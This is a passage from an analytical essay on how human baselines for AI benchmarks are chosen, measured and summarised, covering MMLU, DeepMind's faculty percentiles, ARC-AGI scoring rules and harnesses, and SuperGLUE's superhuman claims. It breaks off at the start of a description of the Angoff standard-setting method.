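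"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the MMLU benchmark, estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%. It bases this on 95th-percentile human scores for exams where they were available, and on educated guesses for the rest. The paper states this openly, but people have repeated the figure without the explanation, and the decimal place makes it look like a measurement. A model that scores 90% is above the estimate by 0.2 points, and the guesses could easily be wrong by more than that.

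The choice of people is also odd. Someone at the 95th percentile of a medical licensing exam has scored higher than 19 in 20 candidates, many of whom will become good doctors, so the cut-off is probably too high for a claim about typical professionals. It also combines the results of different people, as an HLE score averaged over specialists in their own fields would, so a model that scores below it could still know more across the 57 subjects than any one person.

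### Ten percentiles among educated adults

One response to these problems is to specify the reference population in advance and use it for everything. Google DeepMind published a proposal of this kind in March 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide those abilities into ten faculties:

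- perception
- generation (producing speech, text and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and managing one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and self-restraint
- problem solving
- social cognition

The system and a large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with questions kept private so that developers can't train on them. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of people it outperforms. There is no overall score, so an excellent result in reasoning can't obscure a poor one in learning.

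Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which in the US means finishing high school. They want to sample widely to see the full range of human ability, but they also want to know how well systems will do real work, which calls on abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and with schooling. This is a fairly sensible compromise, but it leaves out every adult who didn't finish school. That may not change the percentiles much in a rich country, but it would exclude a great many people worldwide. The proposal doesn't specify which country or countries the sample should represent.

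Ten separate percentiles are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty taken alone, but the half it beats at memory need not be the half it beats at reasoning. If the ten faculties were completely unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only one person in 1,024 on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be much higher, though still below 50%. Most people would likewise fall below the median on at least one faculty, so doing the same does not show that a system is worse than a typical person.

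The problem nearly disappears at the 99th percentile, a threshold Burnell and colleagues also discuss. At most 1% of people outperform the system on each of the ten faculties, so at most 10% outperform it on one or more, and it matches or beats at least 90% of people on all ten.

So far this is a plan. The profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems, and the team says that good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The team also doesn't offer the percentiles as a way to decide whether to deploy a system, which it says requires testing the system on the work itself.

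### The whole world as the reference population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, choose the widest group available, which is everyone alive. They start by placing questions on a scale according to how many people could answer them. If p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, the level of the question is

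L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the logarithm. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0. One that 1 person in 10 can answer is at level 1, 1 in 100 is level 2, and 1 in 1,000 is level 3. A system that copes with level 2 questions is doing what 1 person in 100 can do. (The paper also uses a version of the formula that adds half a level, under which the 1-in-100 question is at 2.5. Anyone comparing levels should check which version they come from.)

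The logarithm is useful at the top end, where percentiles bunch together. The 99th and 99.9th percentiles are less than one point apart, but they correspond to levels 2 and 3, and only a tenth as many people reach level 3 as reach level 2.

There is a separate scale for each of 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model reads each question and rates how much of each kind it demands, following written rubrics from an earlier project called ADeLe. The harder part is finding p. Romero and colleagues collected questions for which human results exist, including:

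- PISA and TIMSS, two international tests of schoolchildren
- ICAR, a set of free reasoning puzzles, which mostly young adults had taken online
- a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of people in Britain who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so the team asked language models to estimate what share of the world would answer each question correctly. Each prompt includes the question, a description of the people who took the test, and the share who got it right. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds correctly answered a PISA question about the length of a man's stride. The model has to use that 19% to estimate the chance that a random person in 2025 would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and so on.

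Romero and colleagues used those estimates to check whether a base of 10 fits, meaning that each step up the rubric leaves a tenth as many people able to answer. It mostly doesn't. Each step divides the number of people by about 32 for volume (roughly how long a task takes), about 5 for knowledge and only 1.6 for comprehension. Level 4 on one scale may therefore be much rarer among people than level 4 on another, so the scales need adjusting before anyone compares systems across them. The adjustments are rough, because each comes from a line through at most five averages. For social cognition the line even slopes the wrong way, so that questions the rubric rates as harder come out as easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples.

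### Asking a language model about the world

The whole scale depends on the language models' estimates, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on cases where they already knew the answer. They gave a model the success rate for a subgroup, such as women or pupils in one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample of the same test. The table compares the models' average errors with those from using the subgroup's own rate unchanged.

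| Test | Five language models | Subgroup's rate, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 percentage points | about 7 |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 percentage points | about 13 |

On ICAR the models helped. On TIMSS they did about as well as doing nothing, and they seem to have been worse at putting the questions in order of difficulty. The correlation between their estimates and the true rates was between 0.53 and 0.71, whereas the unadjusted rates managed 0.83. (The paper averages the unadjusted figures by country, so the comparison isn't exact.)

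The errors also differ between groups of countries. In one cluster, which includes the United States, England and Australia, the TIMSS correlation was about 0.59. In another, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was 0.02, which is essentially no relationship. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method fails systematically rather than randomly, getting worse as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. They may be right, but the scale is supposed to describe the world's population, most of which lives outside the English-speaking countries.

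Even perfect results on these checks would not show that the scale is accurate, because the checks only extrapolate from part of a sample to the whole sample, which includes that part. To build the scale, a model has to extrapolate from 15-year-olds in school to a population that includes infants, people who never went to school and people with dementia. Nobody has tested such a population, so the size of the error is unknown.

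Disagreement among the models gives some idea of it. The paper reports that on TIMSS, DeepSeek-v3.1's estimates for the world were on average 9 points away from the success rates of the people who took the test, while the other four models' estimates were 43 to 45 points away. If they were judging the same questions, DeepSeek's estimates must have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. With B = 10, the difference between half the world and 15% of it is about half a level, and a smaller B makes it larger.

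So the formula is sound as a definition, but the levels are not yet measurements of the world's population. I trust them more for questions like ICAR's than for questions that depend on what people learned at school.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reach "human-level" on such a scale more easily when the reference group includes babies and people with cognitive decline than when it consists of healthy, educated adults. They answer that the world's population only sets the scale's units, and that researchers can then use the scale to compare pupils, surgeons or AI systems with each other.

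### When the question is about a job

Neither proposal suits a hospital that wants to know whether a system can do a specialist's work. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 practises a medical speciality. With B = 10, a task that all of these specialists and nobody else can do is at level 4, and a task that only half of them can do is at level 4.3. Routine work and work that half the specialists cannot do are therefore less than a third of a level apart, which is much too small a difference to detect given the errors described above.

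Educated adults in general are no better as a comparison group. As the GPQA scores showed, a system can score well above non-experts but well below experts. Someone who saw only its percentile in a general sample might think it was ready for laboratory work.

For a claim about a job, the reference population should be people who do that job to a standard that employers or regulators accept. This is narrower than "experts". The MMLU line was based on exceptional exam-takers, and Martínez's last group had passed an exam but hadn't necessarily practised. Someone who wants to replace or assist ordinary practitioners needs a sample of them, including competent ones who are slower and less brilliant. A claim that a system beats the best in the field requires a sample that includes those people.

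The task has to match as well, and a written exam is a poor match for most jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is closer to the work. It rates software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds how long a task can be before a system starts to fail it. Romero and colleagues consider this more meaningful than a benchmark average, but they note that the people involved are a very specific group. That is a problem for a claim about humans in general, but an advantage for a claim about software engineers, provided that the group is typical of them.

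Specialists are expensive and busy, so expert samples tend to be small. Recruiting specialists and testing them under fair conditions is also difficult. Comparisons with them support only narrow claims. For example, parity with radiologists at reading chest scans is no evidence of parity at deciding which patients to scan. But for anyone buying a system to read chest scans, parity with radiologists is much more useful to know than a percentile among adults who have never read one.

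### Whether human norms fit a machine

The same score can mean different things for two people, yet we have assumed so far that it means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

A physics test designed to measure problem solving has 50 questions of familiar textbook types and 50 unfamiliar ones. Ana gets 40 right in each half. Ben has memorised a huge stock of worked solutions, so he gets all 50 familiar questions right but only 30 of the others. Both score 80. Most people who take the test, like Ana, do about equally well on the two halves, so experience suggests that someone with a score of 80 will solve about 80% of new problems, but Ben will solve only 60%. Someone who did equally well on both halves and was only as good as Ben at new problems would have scored 60, so Ben's score overstates his problem-solving ability by 20 points.

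If there were a group of people like Ben, the test would lack measurement invariance for them. A test is invariant if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the ability and g is the group.

GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam. Compared with people who passed, it was at the 69th percentile for multiple choice and the 15th for writing. Human candidates who do well on one half usually do well on the other, so a score of 298 suggests that a law graduate writes decent essays, but the same inference doesn't hold for GPT-4.

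Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026, first released in 2025) that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead. In their view, the makers of a psychological or educational test calibrate it on a particular population. The test still produces scores outside that population, but researchers have to establish again what those scores mean.

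Their worked example is a personality test. It assumes that each answer depends on an underlying trait:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer, α is a starting value, ξ is the trait, ε is noise, and λ (the "loading") is how strongly the trait affects the answer. On one item, people rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). Sühr and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-4 a hundred times and got a loading of 0.25, so open-mindedness as the test defines it explained only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers.

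A model can easily match the human average on this test. On its five-point scales, people average between 2.89 and 3.66, depending on the trait. Some items are reverse-scored, so a model that picks the same option every time will often score near the middle, close to the human average. A matching average is therefore weak evidence that the model shares the trait.

The mix of questions in a benchmark also affects comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so in a simple average over questions, a ten-point gain in law counts for as much as a 58-point gain in chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would raise its score, but Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that this raises its general intelligence.

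### How strong the evidence is

The personality example is less damaging than it first appears. The test picks up lasting differences between people, whereas a hundred runs of GPT-4 differ mainly because the model chooses some of its words at random. We would therefore expect weak loadings even if the test could distinguish one model from another. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputable.

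Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoid this problem by treating each model as one individual and observing its behaviour. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Then they had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores didn't predict behaviour in these tasks. For sexism and racism, models that looked better on the questionnaire even tended to behave worse in the task. The questionnaires had seemed to work at first because models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, much as people do, with a correlation of 0.47.

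Some models also changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which shouldn't matter much to a person. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

The study was limited to one practical task for each attitude. The mismatch may simply arise because developers train models to reject openly offensive statements, and that training may not reduce subtle bias in a reference letter. Still, anyone relying on human norms should worry about a test whose results agree with other tests but not with behaviour.

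Both studies concern personality and attitudes, though, while most "human-level" cut-offs concern ability. A model can disagree with a sexist statement and then write a sexist letter, but an ability test requires it to do the task itself, such as solving an equation. The evidence on ability tests is thinner. Fodor observed that models did about equally well on GPQA's easy and hard questions, while people did not. That finding and the split in GPT-4's bar exam results both suggest that human norms may mislead about a machine's abilities, but neither is a proper test of invariance. It seems that nobody has yet shown how much or how often the norms mislead.

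Sühr and colleagues also warn that results like the bar exam's can cause practical harm by encouraging misplaced trust in AI. Their example is three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system. The worry is reasonable, but they offer no evidence that exam scores had influenced those lawyers.

### Measuring abilities separately

Romero and colleagues don't mention the position paper, but their work contains a reply to it. Engineers measure engines in horsepower without assuming that engines resemble horses. Similarly, researchers can use people to set the units of a scale and then measure machines on it, as long as the scale covers one ability at a time. Romero and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models, like people, failed more often on harder tasks, provided that the researchers had a good measure of difficulty. If that holds in general,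 a shared scale is possible even if people and machines work differently.

Burnell and colleagues similarly focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it. They would test each faculty with several kinds of task so that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one task's format.

Separate scales would show the difference between Ben and Ana, which a single total of 80 hides. One of the 18 scales measures atypicality, or how unusual a question is. If the designers of the physics test had sorted the questions that way, they would have seen Ben's success fall as the questions became less familiar while Ana's stayed level.

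But a separate scale only reveals a difference that somebody thought to look for, and only if the scale works. Atypicality has the loosest fit of the scales for which Romero and colleagues report one, and its ratings explain only 12% of the variation even in the averages. Each scale can also fail in the same way as the whole test did. A system might do well at "logical reasoning" because the published puzzles were in its training data, and its level would then overstate its ability, as Ben's score overstated his.

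The two sides are closer than the position paper's title suggests. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models and that comparing models with people can be informative, but they reject inferring a human trait from a score. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to claims about marks alone, such as "GPT-4 outscored 45% of the first-timers who passed", which need no measurement invariance. Claiming that GPT-4 would make a better junior lawyer than 45% of them requires either measurement invariance or direct evidence from legal work.

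Before relying on human norms, someone with access to the individual answers can make a rough check by finding people whose total scores are close to the system's and comparing which questions they and the system got right. If the system loses marks on much the same questions as they do, the human norms are probably a fair guide to its other abilities. If it gets nearly all the familiar questions right but does far worse than they do on the rest, its percentile still describes its score correctly but poorly predicts how it would do the work.

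## Measuring human performance and reducing it to one number

Once the reference population is settled, someone has to test a sample of it and turn the results into a single score. Both steps leave a lot of room for choice. In one recent AI test made of small video games, people finished only 42% of the public games they started, yet the test's makers also say, correctly, that humans can solve 100% of its games.

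### Choices in a baseline study

*VISTA* (2026), which tests AI on visual games and puzzles, takes its human scores from three earlier studies. One tested 486 members of the public, another 106 people from Prolific, and the third 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. An average from 16 people can be usable if people hardly differ on the task, but if one person gives up early and scores 40 instead of 90, the average falls by about three points.

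How participants are recruited can matter as much as how many there are. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the video-game test, put a preview of it online in July 2025. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games, most of them successfully. The 42% comes from people the foundation later paid to visit a test centre in San Francisco. The two groups didn't play all the same games, but people who seek out puzzles online are probably better at them than average.

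Participants also need a reason to try. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that people in San Francisco received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A few still rushed with little effort, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus, and the foundation excluded their sessions. That is reasonable, but excluding weak results raises the human score, so a study should report how many sessions it excluded and by what rule.

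How much practice people should get before a test depends on the claim. The foundation wants to know how well people learn something new, so nobody saw a game before playing it. If the claim is about skilled work, people should get a few practice questions first, or they may lose marks because the answer format is unfamiliar.

Time limits are harder to match, because minutes of a person's time can't be converted into an amount of computing. A study can still record how long people had and how long they took. In San Francisco the staff asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed had stopped long before the limit. Stopping early may have been sensible, since people earned $5 for each game they finished and easier games were waiting. The 42% therefore partly measures how willing people were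 to continue.

The tools that people are allowed to use in a test should also match the claim made about human performance. Doctors at work can look things up, so a test that forbids this only supports a claim about doctors working from memory.

People and the system should answer the same questions. Testing people on a random subset saves money, but the subset may be easier or harder than the full test. The simplest solution is to report the system's score on that subset too, which costs almost nothing.

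A newer problem is that participants may use AI themselves. Suppose people average 60 on a test without help, a chatbot gets 90, and three in ten online participants paste in the chatbot's answers. The "human" average is then 69. Supervised testing in person largely prevents this, while an online study can only forbid it and look for signs, such as long answers that arrive within seconds. Sometimes, though, participants should be allowed to use AI. If an employer's staff already use it and the employer wants to know whether a system could do the work alone, it should test the staff with their usual tools.

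### "Superhuman" scores on language tests

By early 2023, AI systems had overtaken the human baseline on several well-known English tests of natural language understanding (NLU). The best systems beat people on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE. On the second version of SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension with questions about Wikipedia articles, the human baseline had fallen to 30th place. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how those baselines had been produced and found mistakes that are easy to repeat with newer systems.

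On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only part of the test, while systems answered all of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test. They scored 89.0 and the best system scored 92.4, a lead equivalent to between three and four of those 100 questions.

Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on six others, and some tasks had no reported rate. Workers on SQuAD's first version were paid $9 an hour and advised to answer five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced the human scores. The two largest gaps in the systems' favour come from the $3.60 task and a task with unknown pay, but this is only suggestive because the tasks differ in many other ways.

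Some of the official answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. In another item, about what affects a moving object's motion, the answer key lists "Mass of the object" as true but "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader loses marks on such items, but a system trained on thousands of similar ones may gain marks by picking up patterns in the errors.

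Some choices favored people. For six SuperGLUE tasks, workers took a short training round, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue, so the baseline excludes the weaker half. Most tasks also combined several people's answers by majority vote, which usually gives a higher score than one person would get. Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody had good evidence for superhuman performance, but also that nobody could show people were still better.

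### What a report should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the reports that AI developers publish with new models. The checklist covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers often treat expert-level performance on these tests as a warning sign, and three of the checklist's items concern human baselines.

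| Item | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, and differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How people were motivated, time they actually took, and any problems |

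A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer some other way to interpret the score. The checklist's sample text describes fifteen experts who each have eight hours and are paid $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. They can use the internet but not AI assistants. The ban on AI assistants appears only in this example, so a developer who let its experts use AI could still get full credit by disclosing it.

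The checklist covers how a study is reported, not how good it is. A study that used three tired experts could satisfy most of it by describing them honestly, though readers would then know that the baseline was weak. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that poorly motivated or poorly equipped people produce a baseline that is too low. This makes a model look impressive in an advertisement but more dangerous than it is in a weapons test, where a developer might therefore prefer a baseline that is too high.

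*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the other seven criteria. The reports predate the checklist, all three assessors helped to write it, and they deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available. The results therefore don't show how the industry as a whole was doing.

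The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead of experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

Reed and colleagues point out a flaw even in the improved comparison. On a test of practical virology, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. The format can make a large difference to the score. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it picked one option and 44% when it had to identify every correct one, though the questions differed slightly.

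### Five human scores from the same five people

Even a well-run study has to reduce many results to one figure. Suppose five people take a long true-or-false test and get 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90% of the questions right. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, so one person's error on a question doesn't make another's more likely.

| Rule | "Human" score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 77% |
| Median | 80% |
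| Best person | 90% |
| Majority vote of the five | about 93% |
| Share of questions that at least two people got right | about 99% |

A system that scores 85% is above human level by the first two rules and below it by the other three. The majority does better than the best person because three people rarely all make the same mistake. In practice, people tend to find the same questions hard, which reduces the advantage.

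SuperGLUE used more than one of these rules. On a task about word meanings, it averaged individual annotators' scores to get 80%, which no leading system reached. On most other tasks the human score came from a vote, so the leaderboard compared systems with a typical individual on one task and a small group on others. *VISTA* has three kinds of human reference. It sets the median player's score to 100 for one set of games, uses average accuracy (92.3%) for a set of visual puzzles, and counts moves for the ARC video-game test.

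The mean or median suits a claim about a typical worker, with some measure of how much people vary. A majority vote suits panel work, such as a second and third reading of a scan. The best person's score depends heavily on how many people took part, since the best of a thousand will usually beat the best of ten. The last rule in the table describes the questions more than the people, because it shows that people can answer them, but possibly different people each time.

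### ARC-AGI-1 and the 85% prize

The ARC tests show how much these rules matter. AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average for each of the original puzzles.

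Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose contests have offered a grand prize for scoring 85% on hidden puzzles. That 85% is the threshold for winning the prize, not a measurement of human performance.

The largest study of people on the original puzzles is *H-ARC*, by LeGris and colleagues (2024), with 1,729 online participants. They averaged about 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles, or almost 99%. The prize line is thus 21 points above the average on the evaluation puzzles and 14 points below the share that somebody could solve. (The contest uses different, hidden puzzles, so the comparison is approximate.)

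The foundation also kept the prize threshold at 85% when the contest moved from ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. People take about 300 seconds to solve each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Keeping the same threshold is reasonable for a prize meant to be hard to win, but it would make little sense if the threshold were a measure of human ability, because people's scores depend on the puzzles.

No team reached 85% in either year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a technology news article from December, reports that four teams have now passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, with a top score of 91.25%.

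### ARC-AGI-2 and "solved by at least two people"

People who took ARC-AGI-2 averaged 60%, and the foundation says each task was solved by at least two people. These figures are compatible. Suppose nine people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.4⁹, or 0.03%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸, or 0.35%. The chance that two or more people solve it is therefore 99.6%.

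Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some would still have fewer than two solvers. If one person in five can solve a task, a group of nine will include at least two solvers only 56% of the time. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the foundation left tasks out of its evaluation sets if fewer than two people solved them. The 100% figure therefore follows from this selection rule and was predictable before the human results were added up.

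A task that nobody can solve may be broken, and two independent solutions are good evidence that a task isn't. But even if every task has been solved twice, it doesn't follow that any one person could solve them all. Someone with a 95% chance of solving each task would get a perfect score on 120 tasks only about once in 470 tries.

A person could also count as having solved a task without completing all of it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a forum post, points out that about a third of the tasks have more than one test grid, and that a person counted as a solver after getting at least one of them right within two attempts. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 hidden tasks that the foundation uses for its public rankings of AI systems. A system that scores 80% falls short of this "human" score of 100% but beats the average test-taker, who scores 60%.

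### How ARC-AGI-3 scores people and machines

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the video-game test, in March 2026. The games come with no instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score for finishing a level depends on how many moves it took:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline, in moves, and a is the number of moves the system made. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

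At launch, the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was the second-best result among ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the ARC Prize Foundation excluded the best player as a possible outlier but still wanted a realistic standard of competent play. If the second-best player needed 10 moves, someone who needed 15 would score (10/15)², or 44%.

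The foundation changed the rule within weeks, on April 14 according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline for each level is now the median player among those who finished it, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number finished. The foundation kept the square but raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that an excellent result on one level can make up for a poor result on another.

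The table applies both rules to ten invented players on one level, half of whom finish it.

| Player | Moves | Score at launch | Score since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8 | 100% | 115% |
| Second | 10 | 100% | 115% |
| Third | 15 | 44% | 100% |
| Fourth | 20 | 25% | 56% |
| Fifth | 30 | 11% | 25% |
| The other five | did not finish | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | | 28% | 41% |

(The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132% on a level. Its text and the ARC Prize documentation both give lower limits of about 115%, which the table uses.)

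The new rule is more lenient, but the average player still scores well under 100%. The "median" player in the table ranks third out of ten because the median excludes the five who failed. *momom2's Shortform*, a discussion forum post, objects to this and calls the claim that humans score 100% while AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers adjusted the analysis until it gave the result they wanted. The complaint about the median is right, but the accusation of p-hacking goes too far, since the foundation published its rules and the very low AI scores reflected real failures.

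On the hardest levels the change makes no difference. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each of the 25 public games. In one game, only 2 of 14 players finished the last level. The slower of the two sets the baseline under the new rule, and would also have set it under the old rule as the second-best of the 14.

Across all the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (the 42% mentioned earlier). The rate ranged from 10 out of 10 on the easiest game to 2 out of 14 on the hardest. As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished, so "humans can solve 100%" is again true because of how the games were selected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest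 in a low figure, because it was explaining why its own model had done badly, but 48% is consistent with the completion rate. Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says that people "reliably score >90%", which is hard to reconcile with either number.

### ARC Prize's reasons for the rule

The foundation has sensible reasons for most of these choices. It counts moves because a system could otherwise finish a game by trying everything, which a person who understands the game doesn't need to do. It squares the ratio because a system that took twice as many moves as the baseline would otherwise earn half marks, which the foundation considers too generous to separate nearly human play from much worse play. It stopped using the second-best player's result as the baseline because luck could affect it. In at least one level, players had no way to know that an early choice would make the lowest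 number of moves impossible, so a baseline set by one lucky run penalized everyone else.

These are good reasons for a scale that ranks systems, but they make its percentages hard to read. A system with 25% on a level isn't a quarter as good as the baseline player. It finished the level in twice as many moves, which many people would call a decent first attempt. The foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the baseline, so any level that a system does finish is worth at least 4%. (The paper's own example, in which a system takes 100 moves against 10 and earns 1%, could not happen on the official leaderboard.)

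The foundation measured how many moves people used, but its $5 bonus rewarded them for finishing a game, however many moves they took. Some players restarted levels to find a shorter solution, but most had little reason to. A bonus for using few moves might have lowered the baseline, and with it every system's score. Systems were in a similar position because, according to OpenAI, nobody tells the models how the test will score them.

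### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Test conditions matter for systems as well as people. A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on hidden games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

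ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several settings of how much the model reasons before it moves. These are three of them.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With no extra reasoning, the model scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than at full effort in the Standard one. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too, so the model had to work out the same game repeatedly.

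ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the foundation believes that a system with fully general intelligence should solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings acceptable if they are available to every customer, but not software written for this particular test. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but accepts this if the settings and costs are clear.

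The comparison that spread immediately after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mistakenly mixed the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard test, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard test alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

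The adapter seems the fairer of the two for comparing models with people. The players in San Francisco did not forget their reasoning after each move, so a model that does is at a disadvantage that has little to do with the games. A harness can also give a model an unfair advantage. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third setup where it could write and run its own programs, and warned that this setup was no longer comparable with the human test because the players had no such tools.

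With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has passed human parity by this measure but denies that this makes it a general intelligence. The parity claim is well supported, because the baseline is the median of people who finished, which is a stricter standard than the average person. The 99.9% figure depends on how hard people tried to save moves, but even if a bonus had led them to use a third fewer, Astra's average would still have been lower.

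Astra's score of 62.7% is higher than the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester, though it is easy to misread as well short of human level. Those testers played the public games, and the hidden ones are harder for people as well, so the average person would probably score less than 48% on them. If so, Astra was already ahead of the average member of the public in the harness that suited it least, and behind only a baseline drawn from the people who succeeded.

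Faisal reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter. The total can't go higher, so any further improvement over people will have to be measured by the number of moves.

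## Placing the cut-off

A good human baseline doesn't determine where the cut-off should go. The practising specialists in the first example averaged 88, so a cut-off of 88 would fail about half of them, even though they all already do the job. A cut-off for whether a system can do that job adequately should probably be lower, but the scores don't show how much lower.

Testing bodies call this problem standard setting, and researchers have published methods for it since the 1950s. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek (1996) quotes Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is the lowest level of performance good enough for some purpose, such as treating common illnesses safely without supervision. The passing score is the number that represents that level on a particular test. Every method of deriving the passing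 score from the performance standard relies on somebody's judgement about either the questions or the people who answered them.

### The Angoff method

William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, recommend roughly this procedure:

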